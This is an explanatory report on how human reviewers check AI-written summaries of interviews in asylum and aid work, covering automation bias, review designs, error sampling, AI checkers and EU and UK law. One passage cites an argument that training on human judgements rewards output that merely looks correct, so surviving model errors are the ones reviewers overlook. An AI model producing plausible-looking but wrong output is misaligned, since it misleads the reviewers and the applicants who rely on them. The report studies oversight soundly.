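There is little direct evidence on whether using AI erodes reviewers' skills. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the research, found that few studies mentioned skill loss and that none had systematically followed people over time to test for it. A proper test would have some caseworkers use AI summaries for a year while others worked without them, then have both groups work from the same transcripts without AI. Most of the experiments above took a few hours and could not have detected a gradual loss of skill.

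### When errors become rare

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

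A majority vote among seven students made this worse. Voting helps when each person is right more than half the time, but hurts below that. If three people each have a 49% chance of spotting a cell and judge independently, the majority will spot it about 48.5% of the time, and larger groups will do even worse.

In a second experiment, workers on a commercial labelling platform labelled images, 20% of which were cancerous. They also received feedback on other images mixed in with these. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were, so what they had recently seen affected what they found. The workers weren't looking for AI errors, and spotting a cell is different from comparing a summary with a transcript, but a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake is in a similar position to the workers who saw fewer cancerous images.

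This invented example shows what could happen when an agency replaces its model with a better one. The agency processes 1,000 outputs with each.

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 90 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 54 | 6 |
| Errors that pass | 36 | 14 |
| Outputs read for each error caught | 19 | 167 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the agency should switch, because total harm falls by 61% even though each reviewer is half as good at catching errors. Without review, the better model would let 20 errors through, still fewer than the old model did with review. But reviewers now read 167 outputs for each mistake they find, and a manager could reasonably ask whether that is a good use of their time.

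The gain can disappear if the agency trusts the better model enough to process three times as many outputs, because 42 errors will then pass instead of 36. The remaining errors may also be more serious. If each does 2.6 times as much harm as before, 14 will do as much damage as the original 36.

The errors that remain in a better model's output may well be harder to see, too. A better model is likely to stop garbling names before it stops turning "I think" into a fact. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses AI-generated research, gives another reason. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, which rewards text that looks correct, so the errors that survive training may be the ones reviewers tend to overlook. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the doctors' trouble with wrong answers that seemed to have support.

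The agency also can't tell how well review is working by counting the errors that reviewers catch. A fall from 54 to 6 could mean that the model is making a ninth as many errors, or that there were 60 flawed outputs and reviewers noticed only one in ten.

### Where people resisted bad advice

Reviewers don't always defer to AI. When the AI disagreed with them, the pathology staff mostly stayed on their own side of the 25% threshold, whether the AI was right or wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial with real patients. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't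 show whether they would have caught its errors.

Review can also remove many mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors may be easier to catch because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and because the clinician who approves the note usually remembers the consultation. A caseworker checking a fluent summary of somebody else's interview does not have these advantages.

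### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. Both reviews express differences in units of standard deviation to compare tests with different scoring.

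| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but on average the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Apparently, reviewers who are better than the AI can pick out its good suggestions, while weaker reviewers overrule some of its correct answers.

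This challenges the idea that a human in the loop is always a safeguard, especially as models improve. But the 2026 figure for the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and results varied widely. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because picking the higher of two scores after measuring them tends to favor the one that got a lucky result. Many of the experiments tested forms of cooperation other than checking a finished output. And an average score gives all mistakes equal weight, while an asylum office might accept several extra small errors to prevent one wrongful refusal. Still, the results mean that an agency can't assume its reviewers improve the output, so it has to compare the output with and without them.

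### Measuring overreliance

Asking reviewers whether the AI influenced them can't measure overreliance. They can report accepting a wrong output only if they know it was wrong, and in that case they would probably have corrected it. They also can't know what they would have decided without the AI. So caseworkers in the Home Office pilot may have been sincere when they said that the summaries hadn't influenced them.

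In Biro's experiment, 75% of the doctors considered the AI drafts safe, although nearly all of them had sent a flawed one. A German trainee told interviewers, "I would never simply adopt it", but three participants in the same study recalled cases in which an AI answer had nearly swayed them. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that 44% of the British GPs who used AI note-taking software said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. The 10–30% can include only errors they noticed. Confidence is also a poor guide, because Rosbach's participants relied on the AI more when they felt surer of their AI-assisted answers.

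Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI when they should. How often people agree with the AI is also a poor measure of this. If 91 of 100 summaries are sound, a reviewer who approves all of them unread will be right 91% of the time.

A useful measurement requires outputs whose errors the researchers know about and a record of what people did with them. Chanda and colleagues used two rates that a team led by Schemmer had defined:

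- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The doctors did so in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3%.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors did so in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%.

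Ideally, a reviewer would score 100% on both accepting correct AI output and rejecting incorrect output. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. An average accuracy score would not show this difference.

Measuring these rates requires people to answer before they see the AI's version, which may make them less likely to defer to it. The rates also suit questions with one right answer better than summaries, which can be partly right. A test with known errors, which the Home Office pilot lacked, would work better for summaries if the errors included missing content and someone also counted the correct passages that reviewers wrongly changed. A comparison group working from the transcripts alone would show which mistakes people make without AI.

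Such tests rarely involve the professionals who review this kind of material. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior, and 20 of them used novices. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual. An agency would therefore learn more by planting errors in ordinary work, as long as someone removes them before they can affect a real case.

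## Which ways of reviewing AI output catch the errors?

The errors reviewers catch depend largely on whether they start from the AI output or the source. Checking each statement in a summary exposes fabrications but not missing content, and few agencies have time to read every transcript twice. They need to know which errors each kind of review finds and how many hours it takes.

### Reading the source first

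The reviewer reads the transcript and writes down the main points before opening the AI summary. Any point in the notes but not in the summary may be an omission. The notes also give the reviewer their own view of the transcript to compare with the AI's.

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 American adults. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. In some rounds the advice appeared at once with an explanation. In others, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table covers only the meals on which the AI was wrong.

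| | Advice at once | Forced to pause | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing people to pause more than tripled their share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing a pause made no significant difference. The three methods also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

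*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a later study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The methods did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered forcing questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both sets and a fourth answered none. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed outputs, but it differed significantly only from the what-if group, not from the group without questions. In an analysis that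 adjusted for participants' traits, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, but these results seem too weak to support that.

The experiment doesn't test reading the source first, because its participants questioned a plan that the AI had already written. A reviewer who starts with the transcript sees the evidence before the AI's version of it. The case for reading the source first is partly logical, because nobody can notice that a passage is missing without reading it or remembering it.

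Reviewers who take notes before opening the summary still have to read the full source, so the summary saves them little beyond the writing. Hurried staff will be tempted to open the summary first, but software can hide it until they save their notes. Reviewers who held the conversation themselves can work faster. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a tool that gives helpline counsellors an editable three-paragraph summary, which they can compare with what they remember. The counsellors also asked to spend less time reviewing and correcting summaries, so they too may be inclined to rush.

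### Explanations and links to the source

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults hard factual questions and answers from a fictional AI. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to web pages or both.

| What came with Theta's wrong answer | Participants who gave the same wrong answer |
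|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% |
| Links | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 76.9% |

Explanations also raised agreement with Theta's right answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%, so they made people more willing to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Explanations were more useful when they were inconsistent, as participants then agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One inconsistent explanation contained the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

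Links reduced overreliance even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they had links but didn't open any. Those who opened links may have been more careful anyway, and they took about twice as long over each question.

*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. This is a good argument for linking output to its sources, since a link to page 37 makes a statement much easier to check. But links can mislead, as with the doctors who gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one.

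Software can do part of the checking. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises evidence about malicious software for security analysts. The language model has to cite an item of evidence for each statement. The system labels statements without a citation as unsupported and deletes those that cite nonexistent evidence, which removed 12.1% at scale. An analyst then approves, edits or rejects the summary. This check takes little effort and is worth copying, but it only confirms that the cited item exists, so a statement that cites a real passage about something else will pass.

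Even accurate citations don't reveal what a summary left out, because they lead only to passages the summary used. Suppose a transcript contains 120 answers and the summary makes 20 statements, each correctly linked to a different answer. A reviewer who opens every link will find no errors, but could miss a police officer's warning in one of the 100 answers that weren't cited. Software could shade the cited answers to show the reviewer what remains, but the reviewer would still have to read the other 100 answers.

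### A checklist for missing content

A checklist gives reviewers something to look for that the summary doesn't mention. Someone who understands the decision should write it before seeing any summaries. For an asylum interview, it might ask:

- Who is in danger, and from whom?
- Did the speaker see each event or hear about it from someone else?
- Which dates was the speaker unsure of?
- Did religion, politics or ethnicity come up, even briefly?
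- Did the speaker ask the interviewer to keep anything private?

Reviewers have to use the transcript to answer the questions on the list, because answers based on the summary will repeat its gaps. The list takes only a few minutes for someone who has already read the interview, but it can't cover everything.

Checklists are common in medicine and aviation, but there is little direct evidence on how much missing content they catch in AI summaries. A small test with an AI reviewer gives some reason for caution. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked a model to judge 30 pairs of computer functions, each pairing a version that had a security flaw with a repaired one. The model judged ten pairs correctly without help, but only five or six with a checklist of points to settle. After working through the list, it was more inclined to call the code safe. People may also treat a completed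 form as proof that nothing is missing, so the last question should be open, such as "What else could change the decision?"

### A second independent reader

If two readers each catch 60% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they will catch 84%. One reader misses 40% of the errors, and the other misses 40% of those, which leaves 16% uncaught.

Two readers are unlikely to miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose half of the errors are easy to see and half are hard, and each reader catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reader alone catches 60% of all errors. Together they catch 99% of the easy ones and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% of all errors.

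Reviewers sometimes use the overlap between two readers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed, but the estimate is too low when the readers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a text contains 100 errors and each reader finds 60, with 45 found by both. The usual estimate of the total multiplies the two readers' counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 60 × 60 / 45, or 80 errors. Together the readers have found 75 different errors, so five appear to remain when there are actually 25.

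Two reviewers with different knowledge, such as a caseworker and a native speaker of the interviewee's language, should be less likely to miss the same errors. They shouldn't see each other's notes until both have finished. One reviewer's objection should be enough to reopen a summary, since requiring a majority can hide errors that most people miss. Using two reviewers doubles the reading time, and it can fail if each reads less carefully because the other will also check.

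### Planting known errors

An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by having a supervisor add 20 known mistakes to ordinary summaries. The supervisor keeps a list of the mistakes and removes them all before anyone uses the summaries. If the reviewers catch 12, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Catching 60 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 50% and 70%.

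The catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers have found 18 real errors, there were probably about 30 originally, so about 12 remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An invented beating is easier to notice than a missing "I think", so the best errors to plant are ones that specialists found in earlier summaries, including passages the AI left out.

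Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, as the extra cancerous images seemed to do for the workers who labelled blood cells. The main drawbacks are the time it takes the supervisor and the risk that a planted error stays in a real file. Managers should also tell reviewers beforehand that errors will be planted, or they may feel tricked.

### Random samples

Staff can estimate how many errors remain after review by checking a random sample. If they check 300 items and find no serious errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is no higher than about 1%. This is because, if the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no serious errors in 300 items would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A 1% rate would still mean 100 serious errors in 10,000 items. When a sample has no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives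 the approximate upper limit.

| Items checked | Serious errors found | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Errors this allows in 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 260 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |

The limit for a small group can be much higher than the overall limit. If 30 of the 300 interviews were in Pashto, the top row applies to Pashto speakers, and almost one in ten of their summaries could have a serious error. An agency that wants the 1% limit for Pashto needs to check 300 Pashto interviews.

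The table also assumes that checkers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with a serious error rate of 1.7%.

### Sending doubtful and high-risk items to specialists

Specialists can concentrate on a small share of the items if the items are sorted reliably. Kekatos and colleagues sort threat evidence by how well other sources support it. Evidence that a second source confirms can trigger an automatic block, less certain evidence goes to an analyst, and the weakest stays in the system as background. One confirming source is weak support when sources overlap. They acknowledge that some of their confirmations were almost guaranteed, because the test samples came from a public database that the system also used for confirmation.

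Reviewing only the summaries that the AI marks as doubtful misses the errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and the AI marks 100 summaries as doubtful, including 20 of those 50. Specialists who read the 100 marked summaries will find an error in one out of five, which is a good use of their time. But the other 30 faulty summaries are among the 900 that they don't read.

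Possible harm is a better reason to send an item to a specialist than the AI's low confidence, and staff can often judge the harm before the AI runs. An interview about a threat to a child should go to a specialist however confident the AI is. The main drawback is delay, because specialists can fall behind if too many items count as high-risk.

### Asking the people who gave the information

The person interviewed can spot what a summary leaves out without reading the transcript. For a single interview, staff can read the summary aloud to that person in their language and ask what is wrong or missing before anyone uses it. For overall findings, staff can meet people from the community and ask what looks wrong.

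Checking the output with the people it describes could catch errors that no other check would, such as the "we" in the Afghan woman's application, but researchers have rarely measured how often it does. People may agree with an official out of politeness or fear, and going back to them costs money and may draw attention to them. A group can also reject a true finding, as when community leaders deny that women are afraid at home, so staff should look into an objection before they delete anything.

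### The Signpost pilots

Signpost, an information service run by the International Rescue Committee (IRC), gives one of the few accounts of human review in aid work that includes numbers. In 2024 it tried a chatbot that suggested replies for its moderators to use when answering displaced people's questions. The IRC reports that early pilots met its quality standards roughly 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but that the replies needed human review before staff could share them safely.

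At those rates, a moderator who used to answer 10 questions an hour would answer almost 17, and about four of the drafts would fall short. The IRC doesn't report how many replies it assessed, how it measured productivity or how many poor drafts the moderators corrected. The figures therefore show that review was necessary, but they don't show whether it worked.

It is also unclear what the 75% measures. Signpost published a quality framework with four parts: sensitivity to trauma, a clear answer to the person's concern, safety, and honesty about what the chatbot can do. It added the fourth after protection staff noticed that the chatbot was ordering people to take action. The team considered a separate score for accuracy but decided that it would partly overlap with the other four. If the pilots used this framework, which the IRC doesn't confirm, a kind and clear reply that gave the wrong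 clinic address might have met the standard.

The IRC concluded that it needed AI that could detect when a task was beyond its limits, check its output for safety and reply directly only once it had proved reliable. It built a platform on which staff define what each AI agent does, what information it uses and which safety rules it follows. Signpost's roadmap for early 2025 includes a go/no-go test before AI replies to people directly, and rules, based on failures in the pilots, for when it must hand over to a moderator. The roadmap also includes automatic evaluation, listed as only 15% complete, with a target of cutting the time staff spend on evaluation by 80%.

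*AI That Works for All* (2026), a report on the programme that helped fund the work, reports pilots in six countries and 9,202 people served. In 2025, cuts to American and European aid affected the project. Heller, who led Signpost, said in a speech that the project gave up its independence and merged its technology team with another at the IRC. The IRC reports that its AI now deals directly with users in some places. None of these accounts gives a later quality figure to compare with the 75%, so they don't show whether the redesign reduced errors.

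### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can compare every transcript with its summary at little cost, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Models from different companies did so in the dialect and hospital experiments. Using another company's model helps only where the two models make different mistakes.

AI checkers also tend to accept other software's findings. In their main experiment, Liu and Gao tested 11 model configurations on code with and without security flaws, and gave them notes from a separate analysis tool, some of them false. With notes that falsely listed a safety check as present, the share of real flaws that models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes. Notes that falsely listed a check as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because models tended to look for the check and find it. In a review of summaries, the equivalent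 danger would be a false note such as "All dates match the transcript."

Telling the models to treat such notes as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new examples. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then give it a list of the notes that failed before it judged the code. This raised one model's accuracy on code with false assurances by 12 points. The gain for another model was half as large and not statistically significant.

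Earlier opinions can sway AI checkers too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing an earlier score influenced AI judges, even though researchers had chosen that score at random. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models that look for evidence themselves. Swapping the order of documents that supported the right and wrong answers changed how often nine of the models chose the wrong answer, by between 8 and 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one. One model chose the wrong answer in about two-thirds of 181 trials even after opening the document that supported the right one.

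These results suggest giving the checking model the full transcript and one statement at a time, without the first model's reasons or any earlier score. The agency also needs to test the checking model in each language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, which covers a humanitarian use of AI, found that automatic safety checks scored English and Farsi answers differently under the same rules.

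AI checking may be weakest on missing content. In the New Zealand Government's *Humanising the machine*, a team testing an AI assistant used GPT-4o mini to score tone and plain language, but found that people were faster and more efficient at judging completeness. A newer model might do better, though an agency would have to measure that on its own interviews. Until then, the AI checker should be able to add summaries to the set that people review, but not remove any. Reviewers shouldn't see which summaries it passed, because they may then read those less carefully.

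### A review plan for 1,000 interview summaries

In this invented example, an aid agency interviews 1,000 displaced people and uses AI to write a summary of each interview with links to the source. Without AI, staff would need 45 minutes to read each transcript and 15 to write a summary, or 1,000 hours in all. The interviewers mark 200 interviews that could affect what happens to the speaker, for example because someone has threatened them. The other 800 will contribute only to a report on general needs.

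| Who reads what | Time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor writes the checklist, plants 40 known errors among the 800 and later removes them | – | 30 |
| A caseworker reads each of the 200 high-risk transcripts and makes notes, then corrects the summary | 60 minutes each | 200 |
| An interpreter reads those 200 summaries to the speakers, who correct them | 15 minutes each | 50 |
| A reviewer opens every link in the other 800 summaries and skims the transcripts with the checklist | 15 minutes each | 200 |
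| After that review, a new reader checks a random 150 of the 800, reading the transcript first | 60 minutes each | 150 |
| Another reader independently repeats 50 of the 150 | 60 minutes each | 50 |
| Staff discuss the overall findings at four community meetings | 5 hours each | 20 |
| **Total** | | **700** |

A second AI also compares every summary with its transcript. It can move an interview into the high-risk group, which adds about an hour of work, but it can't move one out.

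The agency counts an error as serious if it could change one of the report's main findings or a decision about a person. If reviewers catch fewer than 24 of the 40 planted errors, the agency releases no summaries from the 800 interviews until it has fixed the problem, perhaps by reducing workloads, and reviewed them again. If the random sample contains one serious error, staff look for the same fault in the summaries of similar interviews. If it contains two or more, they stop using the AI summaries and summarise the remaining 650 interviews by hand.

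If the readers find no serious errors in the sample, the agency can be 95% confident that at most 14 of the 800 summaries have one, assuming the readers miss nothing. The 50 interviews that have two readers give some indication of how safe that assumption is. If 16 of the 800 summaries still had serious errors, the sample would trigger the switch to manual work about 83% of the time.

The plan saves 300 hours, or 30%. This figure accounts for the time everyone spends checking, unlike the Home Office pilot's figure of 23 minutes per case. All of the saving comes from the 800 lower-risk interviews. Each high-risk interview takes 75 minutes, longer than it would without AI, so there the summary serves more as a second reading than as a way to save time.

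The saving also disappears if reviewing each of the 800 summaries takes 38 minutes instead of 15. Switching to manual work would add 650 hours, for a total of 1,350, so on average the plan saves time only if the chance of a switch is below about 46%. The chance is roughly that high when 8 of the 800 summaries still have a serious error after review. An agency that expects more errors than that would probably finish sooner by writing the summaries itself.

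## What may be done with people's data, and how can they contest the result?

The review plan for 1,000 interviews assumes that the agency is allowed to put them into an AI system. Someone has to settle that before any review, because reviewers cannot take back a transcript once it has been uploaded.

Under the UN system's 2022 principles for the ethical use of AI, each use should be justified, appropriate to its context and limited to what its purpose requires. An agency that wants to know how many families lack blankets can count tick-box answers instead of uploading an hour of testimony. If it wants to know why families fled, it may need the testimony but not the audio or the names of relatives.

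Guidance from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum of UN and other aid agencies, bases the sensitivity of data on the harm that exposure could do in a particular place. Even a list of wells with no people's names in it can be sensitive if an armed group wants to know where people gather.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published an AI policy in 2024. Vinck and Pham call it a practical framework because it derives its requirements from humanitarian principles such as precaution and "do no harm". For an interview, precaution would mean keeping the transcript out of an AI tool unless staff can find out who can read it and when the supplier deletes it.

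### Consent from people who need help

People queuing for food rarely feel free to refuse to fill in a form. Vinck and Pham point out that people often have to take part to register or receive services, and that they can't choose meaningfully when nobody can foresee how their data will later be used. Consent can also be partial. The displaced woman in the first example agreed to talk but asked the aid worker not to write down her village. If she named it on the recording, uploading the file would go against her request even before the AI produced a summary.

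In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency had collected data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled, to check who might return. Refugees said that staff had told them they were registering for aid. The agency replied that it had asked for consent to share the data. The dispute did not involve AI, but it shows that a ticked consent box is weak evidence of what someone understood.

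The ICRC's handbook on data protection warns that aid organisations often can't rely on consent and should look for another legal basis, such as protecting someone's vital interests. Using another basis is more honest than asking people to sign a consent form they aren't free to refuse, but it also removes their chance to say no. An agency can restore some choice by offering the same help to people who don't want AI to process their words, and having staff summarise those interviews. If nobody ever refuses, staff should check whether people know they can.

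### Removing names is not enough

Suppose a camp holds 10,000 adults. One in 50 comes from the speaker's village, one in 40 was a teacher and one in eight has five children. If these traits are unrelated, an average of 0.6 other people share all three, and the description has a slightly better than even chance of fitting nobody else. Adding the month of arrival, shared by one adult in ten, raises that chance to about 94%. Replacing the village with a district where one in five of the adults comes from would make the speaker harder to find, but the agency couldn't tell which village needs a teacher.

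Vinck and Pham warn that anonymised data can also support harmful inferences about whole communities. Suppose 200 properly anonymised interviews show that families from one valley pay taxes to rebels. A soldier at a checkpoint could use that finding against anyone whose identity card lists the valley as their place of birth, without knowing who was interviewed. The interviewees cannot consent to that risk on their neighbours' behalf. Redacting individual transcripts won't reduce the risk, because it comes from the finding itself. The agency may have to report the result for a larger area, delay it or withhold it.

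### Suppliers, redaction and local models

A supplier may keep prompts and answers to detect abuse, fix faults or train later models, depending on the contract. A court can also order it to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order applied to new chats until that September. The order exempted some business customers, which is a good reason to read the contract before uploading anything.

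Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office's summariser, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, stores its data on Amazon's. The ministry's control of that data therefore depends on contracts that applicants can't see, although the arrangement doesn't show that either company reads or reuses asylum interviews.

Staff who paste an interview into a personal chatbot account have no such contract. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a British ruling on lawyers' use of AI, treats uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT as placing them in the public domain. Staff should expect courts to take this stricter view, even though a prompt goes to a company's servers rather than a public web page. A ban alone may just move the practice onto private phones, so an agency that forbids these tools needs to offer an approved one that works.

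| Protection | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting text before upload | The supplier doesn't receive the names | The story may still identify the speaker |
| Encryption | Thieves can't read stored or intercepted files | The model needs readable text while it works |
| A contract requiring deletion | Routine storage and training on the data | Court orders and break-ins |
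| A model on the agency's own computers | No AI supplier holds the data, and the model changes only when the agency changes it | Theft, seizure, dishonest staff, wrong summaries and harm to groups |

Redaction software also misses some identifying details. If it finds 98% of them and its misses are independent, an interview with 30 such details has a 45% chance of keeping at least one. A person should therefore check the redacted text before upload whenever identifying someone in the interview could put them in danger.

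Running a model locally avoids sending data to an outside supplier but solves little else. In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that intruders had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families. An aid office with one overworked technician may protect a computer less well than a large cloud company would. A model small enough for that computer may also do worse in Pashto or Rohingya, so the agency could be accepting more errors in return for a lower risk of exposure. It has to measure those errors before it can judge whether running the model locally is worthwhile.

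### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that help authorities examine asylum applications. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and overrule the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

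These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation moved the date for asylum systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless they change the design significantly before then. An asylum office that introduces a summariser in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

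Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires awareness of automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI and still did worse when its advice was faulty. A supplier might also argue that a summariser isn't high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that pose a significant risk to people's rights, for instance by materially influencing a decision. A summary that drops the reason for an asylum claim could easily influence the decision in this way, but the supplier is the first to judge whether the exemption applies.

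Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them significantly. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards.

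Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Someone significantly affected by such a decision is entitled to information about it, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as religion or political opinions, which most asylum files contain. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. Ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful involvement, so a government that uses AI could also widen the definition of adequate review.

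For now, the most detailed account of what counts as human involvement is a draft from the data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer of each decision should understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome, and must act before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have had no human involvement. By this standard, only the caseworker can supply the human involvement in an asylum decision, not the specialists who sample Home Office summaries.

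### Why a summary can escape these rules

The British safeguards apply to decisions, and the caseworker, not a summary, decides whether someone is a refugee. The regulator's earlier guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, explains that a process isn't solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it.

The Iranian applicant whom an officer warned about the prayer house could hypothetically be refused in two ways. Software could miss the warning and refuse the claim by itself, or it could leave the warning out of a summary and a caseworker who has skimmed the transcript could refuse the claim. Both refusals result from the same missed warning, but the applicant would clearly get the Act's four safeguards only in the first case. In the second, the applicant would have to show that the caseworker's involvement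 wasn't meaningful, without knowing that a summary existed.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in 2023. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A court might extend this to summaries, but a summary, unlike a score, usually doesn't point towards an outcome. The ruling also doesn't bind British courts.

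LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services from a London innovation body, notes that many decisions outside Article 22 still require human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public-sector rules.

### The opinion on the Home Office tools

Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), signed by three barristers in February, applies these wider duties to the Home Office's summariser and policy search tool. It concludes that parts of the current practice are probably unlawful, but doesn't argue that the law forbids all use of AI in asylum work.

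The barristers argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that AI is involved and how, and to receive its output. An applicant is well placed to correct a summary of their own words. Data protection law also gives people rights to see and correct their personal data. There is an exemption for immigration control, but it applies only where using those rights would be likely to prejudice that control. The barristers can't foresee how it would apply here.

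They also argue that the Home Office has a heightened duty to investigate the tools before relying on them. It should measure how often they are wrong and check whether they make decisions worse, whether they disadvantage particular groups and whether something simpler would work, then keep monitoring them. A simpler tool could, for example, list the paragraphs of a transcript that mention torture and leave the caseworker to read the applicant's own words. Such an index would not restate the applicant's uncertain claims as facts, although it could miss relevant passages.

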